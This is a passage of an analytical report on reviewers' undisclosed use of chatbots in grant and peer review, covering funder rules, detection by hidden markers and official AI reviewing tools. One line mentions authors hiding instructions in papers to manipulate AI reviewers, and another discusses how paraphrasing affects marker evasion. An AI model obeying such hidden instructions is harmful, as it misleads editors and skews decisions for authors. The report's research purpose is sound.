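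Outsiders can't scan grant reviews for AI-written text as they can ICLR's. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone* (2025) notes that grant reviewers often remain anonymous and that applicants may not see the full reports. An odd score isn't much evidence of AI use either, because reviewers rarely agree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals.

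### What five funders forbid

NIH has the broadest ban. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using LLMs or other generative AI for "analyzing and formulating peer review critiques". The agency's reason is that nobody can guarantee where AI tools send or store the data. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply before the panel meets. NIH may make exceptions for accessibility technology if the reviewer declares it beforehand. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban, and NIH (2026) restated it in May without loosening it.

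The ban goes further than its stated reason requires, because a model running offline on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send data anywhere. Several scientists pointed this out on NIH's blog in 2023, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, called the ban a "technophobic retreat" and said he would rather have ChatGPT review his proposals than a lazy person. But NIH would need to know how AI compares with its typical reviewers, not only with lazy ones.

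The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) confidentiality rule, set out in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), forbids reviewers to upload proposals, review information or related records to any generative AI tool the agency hasn't approved. NSF treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its firewall as entering the public domain. Reviewers may still give a chatbot information that is already public. *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reported that NSF had approved no tools when the rule came out.

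The upload rule still appears to stand. NSF has since changed its definition of research misconduct. For awards from December 2025, the definition covers fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. It applies to reviewing proposals too, but it doesn't make using a chatbot misconduct in itself.

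UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, bans generative AI from assessment with one exemption. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, in force in July 2026, allows reviewers to refine their language with it if they enter no part of the application. They may not use it to understand, summarize or evaluate the content. UKRI cites confidentiality as one reason and says it selects assessors for their own knowledge and judgement. It can bar offenders from reviewing or from applying for funding, even indefinitely, but only after someone makes an allegation and UKRI learns that an inquiry has upheld at least part of it.

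The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, was once more relaxed about AI use. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban "unpoliceable" in Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*. In March 2026 the council adopted guidelines that combine a confidentiality rule with a ban on delegating the evaluation. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers from using even a private, local model to summarize a proposal in place of reading it, because understanding the proposal is part of their job. They also can't ask an AI tool for a first draft or for points they have missed, but they can use a secure local tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, provided it adds no judgements.

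The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the only one of the five with a general disclosure duty. Its policy, introduced on 28 April, allows assessors to use AI only for the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of their drafts (ARC, 2026). Putting application material into a public chatbot is a serious breach of confidentiality. The council will ask assessors about their AI use and expects them to answer openly. It says the policy protects applicants' ideas and keeps assessments grounded in expert judgement. Australia's health research funder released a similar policy the same day (NHMRC, 2026).

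The table applies the five sets of rules to some common cases. Where a funder hasn't addressed a case directly, the answer is an interpretation of the wording of its rules.

| Case | NIH | NSF | UKRI | ERC | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Ban | Confidentiality rule | Ban except for language help | Ban on delegation, plus confidentiality | Ban except for language help, plus disclosure |
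| Paste the proposal into a public chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Have a public chatbot fix the grammar of a critique, with no proposal content | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Have an offline model summarize the proposal to save reading it | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Have an offline model expand bullet points | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Allowed with conditions | Probably forbidden |
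| Tell the funder about permitted use | Only for accessibility tools | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty | Yes, when asked |

A reviewer for UKRI or the ERC is therefore allowed to polish a critique with a chatbot without disclosing it, but doing the same for NIH would break its rule. Many scientists review for more than one funder, so some violations are probably honest mistakes.

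Funders allow themselves more use of AI than they allow their reviewers. UKRI, Wellcome and five other British organizations revised a shared policy in June 2026. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* forbids reviewers to put applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews, but lets the funders process applications with secure tools. The funders also promise not to let generative AI make funding decisions. Three months later, an academic network called CRANE used AI to reject half the proposals in a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed to look at all the applications again after a backlash. Applicants could object because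 they found out, which would have been much less likely if three panellists had privately done the same thing.

### The Australian case of 2023

The best-known accusation against grant reviewers was made when the ARC had no specific rule on AI. On 30 June 2023, ARC Tracker, a Twitter account that follows the council, reported that several Discovery Projects applicants had received assessments that mostly repeated their own proposals. One contained the words "regenerate response", a button label in ChatGPT at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant assessors accused of using ChatGPT to write feedback* (2023).

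That label is strong evidence that the assessor copied text from ChatGPT. The evidence about the other reports is much weaker, because people also write bland reviews.

The applicant who found the label told Research Professional News (2023) that the report was "very bland" and contained no opinions. It was also fairly positive. Applicants could see assessors' comments but not their scores, so the applicant couldn't tell whether the score was fair. Replies to the assessors were due in less than a week, and the applicant didn't know whether to respond to that report.

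The ARC first advised assessors not to use AI, saying that releasing application material to such tools could breach confidentiality. *Minister puts ARC on notice after ChatGPT used in grant assessments* reported that Jason Clare, the education minister, told the ARC to reform its oversight of assessments. On 7 July the ARC banned generative AI from assessment and said it would remove any report it suspected of inappropriate use. Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”* reported that the ARC removed the report with the button label after the applicant's university complained. When asked whether it had discovered any AI use, the ARC said it wouldn't disclose confidential information.

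ARC Tracker's operator objected that the council had not specified any way of checking and that dozens of other ChatGPT assessments could be getting through. The operator wanted applicants to be able to flag "zombie reviews", which merely repeat the application, whether or not AI wrote them. Nobody would then have to prove how the assessor produced the text. But applicants have little reason to flag an empty review that praises them, because they could lose a good score.

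The total ban lasted until April 2026, when the council allowed the limited language help described above. It kept the rule that it will remove an assessment on suspicion alone. This protects applicants from assessments generated by a chatbot, but they could lose a careful, favourable assessment if the suspicion is wrong.

### Nobody knows how common it is

No survey or detector study appears to have measured how many grant reviewers use LLMs. In 2023, NIH staff wrote in *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* that they were "hearing stories" about reviewers doing so, but they gave no number. James Wilsdon, who studies research policy, made the plausible prediction in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that reviewers will use the same AI agents as applicants.

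The published studies of AI in grants mostly concern applicants. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of projects funded by NIH, NSF and UKRI for typical LLM wording. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the share of LLM text in NSF and NIH abstracts with the kind of mixture model that Liang and colleagues applied to conference reviews, and found that the share rose rapidly in both submissions and awards. Neither result shows how reviewers wrote their critiques. NIH runs AI detection on applications, according to the Federal Register (2025), but it doesn't appear to have announced similar checks on critiques.

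The conference figures are no substitute for data on grant panels. Machine-learning researchers may use LLMs more than historians or clinicians do, and Liang and colleagues detected no rise in LLM use in reviews for Nature's journals, which suggests that the field or venue matters. Grant reviewers also face different rules and penalties. They write a different kind of text, on which the detectors' error rates may differ.

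It isn't clear whether the rate for grants would be higher or lower. Panellists have good reason to read the proposals if they may have to defend their critiques in front of colleagues, and good reason to obey the rules if they could lose access to funding. But proposals can be long and draw on several kinds of expertise, which makes a quick summary tempting. NIH also recently cut panel discussion, so fewer reviewers had to defend what they wrote.

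Even a low rate could affect many applications. If a share r of critiques came from an LLM, and each application had three independent reviewers, then

chance that an application gets at least one LLM critique = 1 − (1 − r)³.

The chance is about 6% for r = 2%, 27% for r = 10%, and 49% for r = 20%. These values of r are illustrative, and the effect on funding would depend on how much the LLM's scores differed from the reviewer's own.

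Funders could estimate how common AI use is, without accusing anyone, by allowing researchers to compare reports from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone* has already classified more than 1.3 million sentences from almost 40,000 Swiss National Science Foundation reports, though it examined gender and academic field. The ARC may get a number sooner, because it promised in its policy to change its online system by mid-2026 to support compliance. If it publishes assessors' answers about AI use, they will show how many admit to it, which is probably fewer than the number who use it.

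### Testing hidden markers on NSF proposals

Funders could also catch some individual reviewers with hidden markers like those ICML put in its papers. Rao and colleagues tried the method on NSF grant proposals and found the telltale phrases in up to 89% of the LLM-generated reviews. However, the test used older models than reviewers use now and did not include real panellists trying to avoid detection. Paraphrasing a review with another LLM might not help such panellists much, because more than 94% of marked reviews in the team's wider tests kept the phrase after paraphrasing.

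False accusations would be very unlikely if the funder chose the phrases at random. Suppose a panel receives three critiques for each of 100 applications, and the critiques contain citations from the team's list as often as ICLR's reviews did. The chance of wrongly flagging even one of the 300 is at most

300 × 0.032 ÷ 109,989,

or about 1 in 11,000.

The method suits funders' rules better than those of a conference that lets reviewers upload papers. All five funders forbid reviewers to put a proposal into a public chatbot, so a flag from such a chatbot would be evidence of a breach even if the reviewer only wanted help with grammar. Exceptions include the ERC's rule that reviewers may upload proposals to a university's internal AI system under strict privacy conditions, though not to evaluate them.

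No funder appears to have announced that it uses hidden markers, and none of the five funders' rules mentions them. A funder that adopted them would have to alter applicants' documents and make sure reviewers didn't blame the applicants, as some did at NeurIPS. It would also need a different version for reviewers who use screen readers, which can read white text aloud.

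## Why official safeguards do not see it

A conference can inspect the reviews it receives, and a university can test the marking software it buys. But neither can see a referee or lecturer put its documents into a personal chatbot account, and the text they send back looks ordinary. The institution finds out only if the person admits it or something from the chatbot remains in the text.

The share of gatekeepers that a safeguard catches is the product of three numbers:

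observed rate = rate of use × share of use that passes through a monitored channel × sensitivity there

A monitored channel is anything the institution can examine, such as the logs of an official tool or the text of a submitted review. Sensitivity is the share of cases in that channel that the safeguard picks up. (The formula leaves out false positives.)

Suppose a university forbids AI marking and 300 of its 1,000 markers do it anyway. Thirty use the university's own chatbot, which keeps logs, and the other 270 use personal accounts. An audit of the logs spots 80% of the cases there, or 24 people. The observed rate is

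0.30 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.024, or 2.4%,

while the true rate is 30%. A perfect audit would raise the observed rate only to 3%. If the university announces the audit and 20 of the 30 switch to personal accounts, the next audit will find about eight people. The university could then report that violations had fallen by two thirds, although nobody had stopped.

The same formula fits ICML's hidden markers. On the rough estimate given earlier, about 26% of reviewers under the ban used an LLM, and the markers caught about 18% of those. If the markers worked on 80% of uploads, then about 22% of the users had uploaded a marked PDF and pasted in the answer:

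0.26 × 0.22 × 0.80 ≈ 0.046,

which is the 4.6% of reviewers whom the organizers flagged. Markers that never failed would have raised this only to 5.7%. Most of the shortfall came from reviewers who used an LLM in some other way.

### Testing the official tool

The largest test of an official reviewing tool took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. In five stages, GPT-5 checked each paper for problems with its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then it drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

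To measure the system's accuracy, the researchers had an LLM plant weaknesses in 120 published papers, creating 783 altered versions. They compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Where the planted weakness was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
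| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Uploading a PDF to a chatbot and asking for a review is much closer to the single prompt. But the 43% doesn't measure the results of a reviewer who does this either. They may use a newer and better model, write a worse prompt or keep only the criticisms they like. They can't copy the official system exactly, because Biswas and colleagues withheld the prompts to make it harder for authors to manipulate future versions. OpenAI also agreed not to retain the conference's papers, but that agreement doesn't cover reviewers' personal accounts.

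In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. These reviewers and chairs knew which review came from the AI and could discount it. When a reviewer privately uses a chatbot and submits its output as their own review, the other reviewers and the area chair don't know to do so.

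The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has also tested several AI reviewers on how well they assess a paper's soundness, and is deploying one of them, according to Kim and colleagues. It has good reason to want help, because it now gets 500 submissions every 19 days, where that many used to take about 60, according to Jessica (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog. But soundness is only one of the three purposes of reviewing that TMLR lists, along with judging whether a paper is interesting and whether it is clear, according to *PaperCritic* (2026). If a TMLR referee privately asks ChatGPT whether a paper is interesting enough to publish, the journal has tested neither that tool nor its answers to that question.

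ICLR used an official tool in a more limited way in 2025, to comment on reviews that people had already submitted. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that the tool sent a comment only if the comment passed automated reliability tests, and that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that the program chairs could see the feedback as well as the reviewer. If a reviewer asks a private chatbot for the same kind of feedback, it doesn't go through those tests, and the chairs can't read the exchange.

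Some authors hide instructions in their papers to manipulate AI reviewers, and filters on an official tool don't protect a reviewer who uses a private tool.

These tests are still worth doing, since AAAI's pilot showed how much better a carefully built system does than a single prompt. But a good result applies only to the system tested, not to all AI use in the review process. New York City's bias audits have the same limitation, since they cover the employer's hiring software but not the chatbot on a recruiter's phone.

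### Signatures, pledges and checkboxes

Many institutions rely on a rule that a human must decide. Ofqual doesn't let AI be the sole means of setting a mark, and ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Such rules make it clear whom to blame, but afterwards the institution has only a name attached to a mark or a review, which doesn't show how long the person spent on the work.

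How much the person contributes seems to matter. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared real reviews that showed signs of LLM assistance with reviews that they had an LLM write entirely. The fully generated reviews gave good and bad papers almost the same ratings. Reviewers who used an LLM themselves were much less lenient than the fully generated reviews. These reviewers were evidently adding some judgement of their own, but their signatures don't show how much.

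Kim and colleagues asked ICML reviewers who had used LLMs how carefully they had checked the output. About 84% said very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The other 17% would hesitate over at least a few claims in reviews they had already submitted and were fully responsible for. Kim and colleagues didn't ask this of reviewers who hadn't used an LLM, some of whom might have hesitated too. Only 11% said that using an LLM had made them feel less ownership of the review. These answers are reassuring only if reviewers judge their own work well, and an earlier study of computer-science reviewing, cited by Kim and colleagues, found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

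Pledges reveal only the violations that reviewers confess, under their own names, to the people who can punish them. NIH reviewers sign an agreement not to use generative AI, and ICML's review form asks reviewers to affirm that they followed the LLM policy. In the anonymous survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. If all 732 had ticked the box, the forms would have shown no violations, even though more than a fifth of the group broke the rule.

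Some people will also declare compliance honestly but mistakenly. ICML's permissive policy didn't make clear whether reviewers could use an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, so a reviewer who believed this was allowed could affirm full compliance without lying.

A pledge still tells people what the rule is and makes a penalty fairer if other evidence turns up later. It may also deter some people from breaking the rule, but ICML's experiment can't show how many, because reviewers under both policies had to affirm compliance.

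### Approved accounts and network logs

An institution can give its staff an approved chatbot and keep logs of what they type. That works for people who use the approved account. Kim and colleagues asked LLM users at ICML which versions of which tools they had used, and some of the answers specified the type of account:

| Type of account | Reviewers (333 mentions) | Area chairs (41 mentions) |
|---|---|---|
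| Standard | 59.2% | 39.0% |
| Pro, Max or Plus | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Free | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Enterprise or university licence | 16.2% | 39.0% |

Only the last row describes accounts that an employer or university is likely to be able to log. If those accounts handled 16.2% of LLM use under ICML's ban, and 22.5% of reviewers used an LLM, a perfect log of every such account would show

0.225 × 0.162 = 0.036,

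or 3.6% of reviewers. That is a generous figure. Most of the LLM users in the survey were allowed to use an LLM, and the permissive policy named enterprise and university accounts as suitable for uploading papers. People breaking a ban presumably prefer accounts that nobody else can inspect.

The table also counts mentions of tools, not people or prompts. Many respondents didn't specify an account type, and "standard" could mean several things. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the account type also doesn't show whether the reviewer followed the rules. Under the permissive policy, a reviewer could upload a paper to an ordinary consumer subscription after opting out of having the data used for training. If two reviewers had identical ChatGPT subscriptions but only one had opted out, only that one could upload a paper without breaking the rule. Under the conservative policy, both would be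 breaking it, and so would a colleague using the most secure university licence available.

Another obstacle in peer review is that the conference makes the rule, but the referee's university holds the logs of its chatbot and may be able to read what the referee typed. The university doesn't normally know which manuscripts its staff have promised not to upload, and the conference has no right to search the university's records. Grant panels have the same problem. It is smaller in grading and hiring, where the employer usually makes the rules and supplies the accounts, but many graders and recruiters also use personal accounts.

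Network logs can show that a laptop connected to ChatGPT, but the connection is encrypted, so they don't normally show what the person typed. At a university where many lecturers use chatbots to prepare classes, a visit to ChatGPT during marking season isn't evidence of AI marking.

### Checks on quality and outcomes

An institution could stop checking how reviews are written and judge only their quality. If private LLM use made reviews noticeably worse, readers would catch the bad ones without having to prove that AI was used.

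ICML's area chairs rated the quality of the reviews they received. Kim and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale from −2.5 to 2.5 to adjust for generous and strict chairs. On average, papers under the permissive policy got reviews rated 0.08 points higher than papers switched to the ban. Part of that difference is probably due to length. The permissive-policy reviews were 250 characters longer, and an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, so length alone would account for about 0.05 points. When the researchers adjusted for length, the difference fell to 0.04.

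Chairs may like long reviews. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. Reviews written with LLMs tend to be longer. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR and NeurIPS reviews with signs of LLM assistance spent more of their text on summary and less on originality. Chairs who prefer long reviews could therefore be favoring reviews with more summary.

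When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to different policies, the difference in quality disappeared (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.112 to 0.097). This doesn't prove that LLM use left quality unchanged, because the policy changed Pangram's rating of only about 13 reviews in 100. Dividing by that share, as we did earlier for scores, shows that LLM use could have lowered a review's quality rating by almost 0.9 points or raised it by about 0.8. If there was such a drop, it didn't show up in the averages, and a chair with three or four reviews of a paper has much less data.

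Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) had also used an LLM for their duties, about the same share as among reviewers. The respondents were less than a tenth of ICML's area chairs, so the share among all chairs could be quite different. ICML had given them no specific guidance, so they weren't breaking a rule. Among the 72 who described their use, 47% had an LLM polish their writing, 46% had it combine the points made in different reviews, and 6% had it draft parts of their own reports. A chair who reads an LLM's synthesis of four reviews may miss signs of AI use that would be obvious in the originals, such as two reviewers making the same odd complaint in the same words.

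#### Finding errors

A review that misses a serious error may come from an inattentive reviewer or a chatbot. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two LLMs review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could have found it. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Adding the figures to the text made them find fewer errors and give higher scores. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't been given.

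Both models are old, and their numbers shouldn't be taken as a guide to current chatbots. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) ran a similar test in November with three Claude 5.5 models and 60 recent papers. They changed five numbers in each paper to contradict the rest of the paper. The models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, yet lowered the paper's score by at most about 3 points out of 100. Even when the researchers removed the experiments section and every table, none of the models took off as much as 10 points on average.

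The newer models did better partly because the tests differed, since Alharbi's errors included reversed conclusions and misdescribed figures as well as wrong numbers. But Nguyen and Bagci's result is more troubling for quality checks. A reviewer who copies such a model's whole answer will submit a diligent-looking review that points out real errors, with a score that barely reflects them. A chair who judges reviews by their text would probably rate it highly.

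Human reviewers often miss errors too. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. An area chair who learns that a reviewer missed an error therefore learns very little about whether the reviewer used an LLM.

#### Inflated scores

Chairs could look for unusually generous scores instead, but a reviewer can avoid detection by changing the score an LLM suggests. In Alharbi's test, average human scores ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, while the LLMs' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers. Scores that uniform would stand out if a reviewer copied them for a whole batch of papers.

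Among real reviews, the differences are much smaller. Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports their findings that those reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and that an AI-assisted review raised a paper's probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

Sharma and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap at ICLR 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for research area, reviews with signs of LLM assistance scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had found a similar pattern in simulated reviewing, where LLM reviewers gave LLM-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points more than matched human-written ones. In the ICLR data, the apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted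 papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality, because LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak.

These studies can't show that LLMs caused the higher scores, because comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, such as how much time they had. ICML's randomized experiment avoided this problem and found nearly identical scores under its two policies. The results are still compatible, since a difference of 0.25 points on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.14 on ICML's shorter one, and the ICML experiment couldn't rule out differences of up to half a point.

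A 0.25-point difference may matter across thousands of papers, but it is too small to show which reviewers used AI. In Sharma and colleagues' data, human reviewers' scores for human-written papers had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, about seven times that difference.

Chairs who ask an LLM to help with the decision may not correct the problem. Alharbi had an LLM act as editor, with access to the paper and both LLM reviews. It agreed with the conference's real decision 60.6% of the time, the same as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. At real conferences, Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reports by area chairs recommended acceptance more often than human ones for the same reviewer scores. Fully LLM-written reports were harsher, which suggests that the chairs weren't simply handing the decision to the LLM.

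#### When there is no right answer to check

Often nobody can tell whether a judgement is correct when it is made. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common reviewing criteria by how reliably anyone can check them when the decision is due. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable to check, soundness and reproducibility as partly checkable, and novelty and significance as not checkable at all. They argue that this makes reviews in which AI has replaced the reviewer's effort hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

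LLMs also seem to be weakest on those uncheckable criteria. At AAAI-26, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, and the system found fewer planted weaknesses in significance than in anything else. Bad advice from a private chatbot could therefore do more harm when it concerns significance than when it concerns a proof, and be harder to notice. The problem is even worse in hiring, because an employer almost never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

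Authors sometimes think they can tell when AI wrote a review. The economist Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, guesses that about half the referee reports he has received recently were written mostly or entirely by AI. His clues include pedantic complaints about formatting and claims that proofs are missing when they are in the appendix. He may be right about many of these reports, but human referees also skip appendices, and ICML doesn't require its reviewers to read them.

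### How the objections hold up

ICML's markers did catch hundreds of people who used private chatbots, so institutions can sometimes detect undisclosed use. Unlike the other safeguards, the markers moved some of that use into a monitored channel.

Telltale phrases can reveal AI use only when the output is prose. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank 30 CVs gets a list of names, and a lecturer may return only a number. Some ICML survey respondents praised the markers but called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. That judgement was premature, since the method had just caught 506 people, but they may be right about the next conference.

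Another objection, which is largely right, is that rules change behaviour even when nobody can enforce them. Pangram rated more reviews as human-written when the organizers randomly assigned reviewers to the ban, and most of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM mentioned the policy. In the formula, a rule that people respect lowers the actual rate of use, which may do more good than a better detector. But the institution can't tell from its observed rate whether this has happened, because few violations could mean that people are obeying the rule or that they have moved to personal accounts.

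An unenforced rule also puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. About 76% of the LLM users in Kim and colleagues' survey said the tools had saved them time, and reviewers who obeyed the ban gave that up. One respondent said such restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The complaint about honest reviewers is fair, but the experiment shows that "nothing" is too strong, at least for reviewers who were willing to accept either policy.

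Private AI use that nobody notices may do no harm when reviewers only polish their wording or look up an unfamiliar term, which make up much of what they admit to. Harm is more likely when the LLM supplies the opinion. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviewers agree with each other too much, both on the same paper and across different papers. Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly so that one person's mistake won't decide the outcome, and that protection is weaker if the reviewers all consult the same model.

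A standard formula shows how much weaker. If n reviews are equally accurate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

effective number of independent reviews = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Four reviews with unrelated errors count as four. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as only 1.6. (The 0.5 is invented, and people who share a field also make some of the same mistakes.) Overlap between reviewers' chatbots is likely. If two reviewers of a paper each use one chatbot and choose independently in the proportions in which ICML's respondents named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chance that both pick the same one of these three is

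0.531² + 0.226² + 0.153² ≈ 0.36.

The area chair would then see two reviewers agreeing and might reasonably take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

Nor does a fair score undo a breach of confidentiality, such as uploading an unpublished grant proposal to a public chatbot.

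## Bans, disclosure rules and supplied tools

Institutions can't see most private LLM use, so their rules depend on gatekeepers' cooperation. To comply with a ban, gatekeepers have to give up a tool that saves them time. Under a disclosure rule, they can keep using it but have to admit that they do. A conference that supplies its own LLM relies on reviewers to use that one instead of the chatbot they already have.

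### What conferences and journals ask of reviewers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) compares the reviewer rules of 63 leading AI conferences and 48 high-impact medical journals as of May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
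| The venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Medical journals were nearly three times as likely as AI conferences to ban reviewers from using AI. Fichtl and colleagues attribute this to medicine's longer tradition of shared publication-ethics rules. Of the 18 medical journals that allowed some use, 15 forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript, while the AI conferences that allowed some use mostly permitted help with language.

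Kim and colleagues sorted individual venues by the kind of help a reviewer may take:

| What the reviewer may do with an LLM | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) |
| Fix grammar, spelling and clarity | Conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Also get help with concepts and background | ACL Rolling Review (language processing), TMLR |
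| No particular use explicitly forbidden, but the reviewer must disclose all of it | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

The bans are broad. CVPR forbids reviewers to generate, translate or paraphrase any part of a review with an LLM, so a reviewer who drafts in Korean can't use one to translate the review into English. If an LLM wrote or "substantially assisted" a review, CVPR may class it as highly irresponsible and desk-reject every paper the reviewer has co-authored. ECCV's ban also covers area chairs' summaries. It applies even to models that run on the reviewer's own computer, so confidentiality can't be the only reason for it. ECCV's penalty clause is nearly the same as CVPR's but omits "substantially", so on paper a reviewer could be punished for having an LLM reword a single sentence.

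Venues that allow LLMs only for language help differ over what text reviewers may give the LLM. ACM forbids reviewers to share a paper's content with an LLM, while *Nature* objects only to unsecured or public tools. Most reviews describe the paper, so a reviewer who pastes a review into ChatGPT to fix the grammar may be breaking ACM's rule.

Journals in a single field can disagree just as much. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, found that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while the publisher of the *Journal of Financial Economics* allows AI help only with language and literature searches. In accounting, *The Accounting Review* allows AI help with language if referees disclose it, while *Contemporary Accounting Research* allows no AI help.

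### How ICLR's disclosure rule met the flood

ICLR 2026 was the first big test of mandatory disclosure. Its reviewers had to report any LLM use, even if only cosmetic. In November 2025, authors began complaining about reviews that seemed to come from a chatbot. Graham Neubig, whose bounty led to Pangram's 21% estimate, received reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and included requests for unusual statistical analyses, according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a *Nature* news story.

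The organizers responded on 19 November. They said reviewers were responsible for any LLM output in their reviews, and that those who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers desk-rejected. ICLR would use detectors to flag suspicious reviews, which area chairs would then judge. Authors who had received such a review could send the evidence to the chairs confidentially. The organizers also promised a further post about the papers they had rejected and the "irresponsible reviewers".

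ICLR's later retrospective described a milder response. The organizers ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and emailed area chairs about those that both labelled entirely LLM-generated. They asked the chairs to treat the label as one aspect of a review's quality, as they would treat a review being very short. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality will lose their place in the reviewing pool. The retrospective doesn't mention desk-rejecting anyone's papers because of a poor review, and it gives no count of flagged reviews, removed reviewers or reviewers who had disclosed LLM use.

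ICLR applied a firmer rule to authors, desk-rejecting every paper with a reference to a nonexistent publication after at least three people had checked and confirmed the problem. The difference is reasonable because anyone can establish that a reference doesn't exist, while a detector's label is only an estimate.

Requiring two detectors to agree probably helped innocent reviewers, though it's hard to say how much. ICLR didn't name its detectors, but if they made mistakes as often as Pangram and GPTZero did in the test by Saha and colleagues, they would wrongly flag 3.1% and 3.4% of polished human reviews. Suppose reviewers had polished half of ICLR's reviews, or about 38,000. Both detectors would wrongly flag about 40 of these if their errors were unrelated (0.031 × 0.034 × 38,000), or about 1,180 if they always made the same mistakes. Either number is tolerable when the only consequence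 is an email to an area chair.

A data leak also disrupted enforcement. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing site and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs to every paper. This removed the original chairs from their papers partway through the weeks when they were supposed to be identifying bad reviews.

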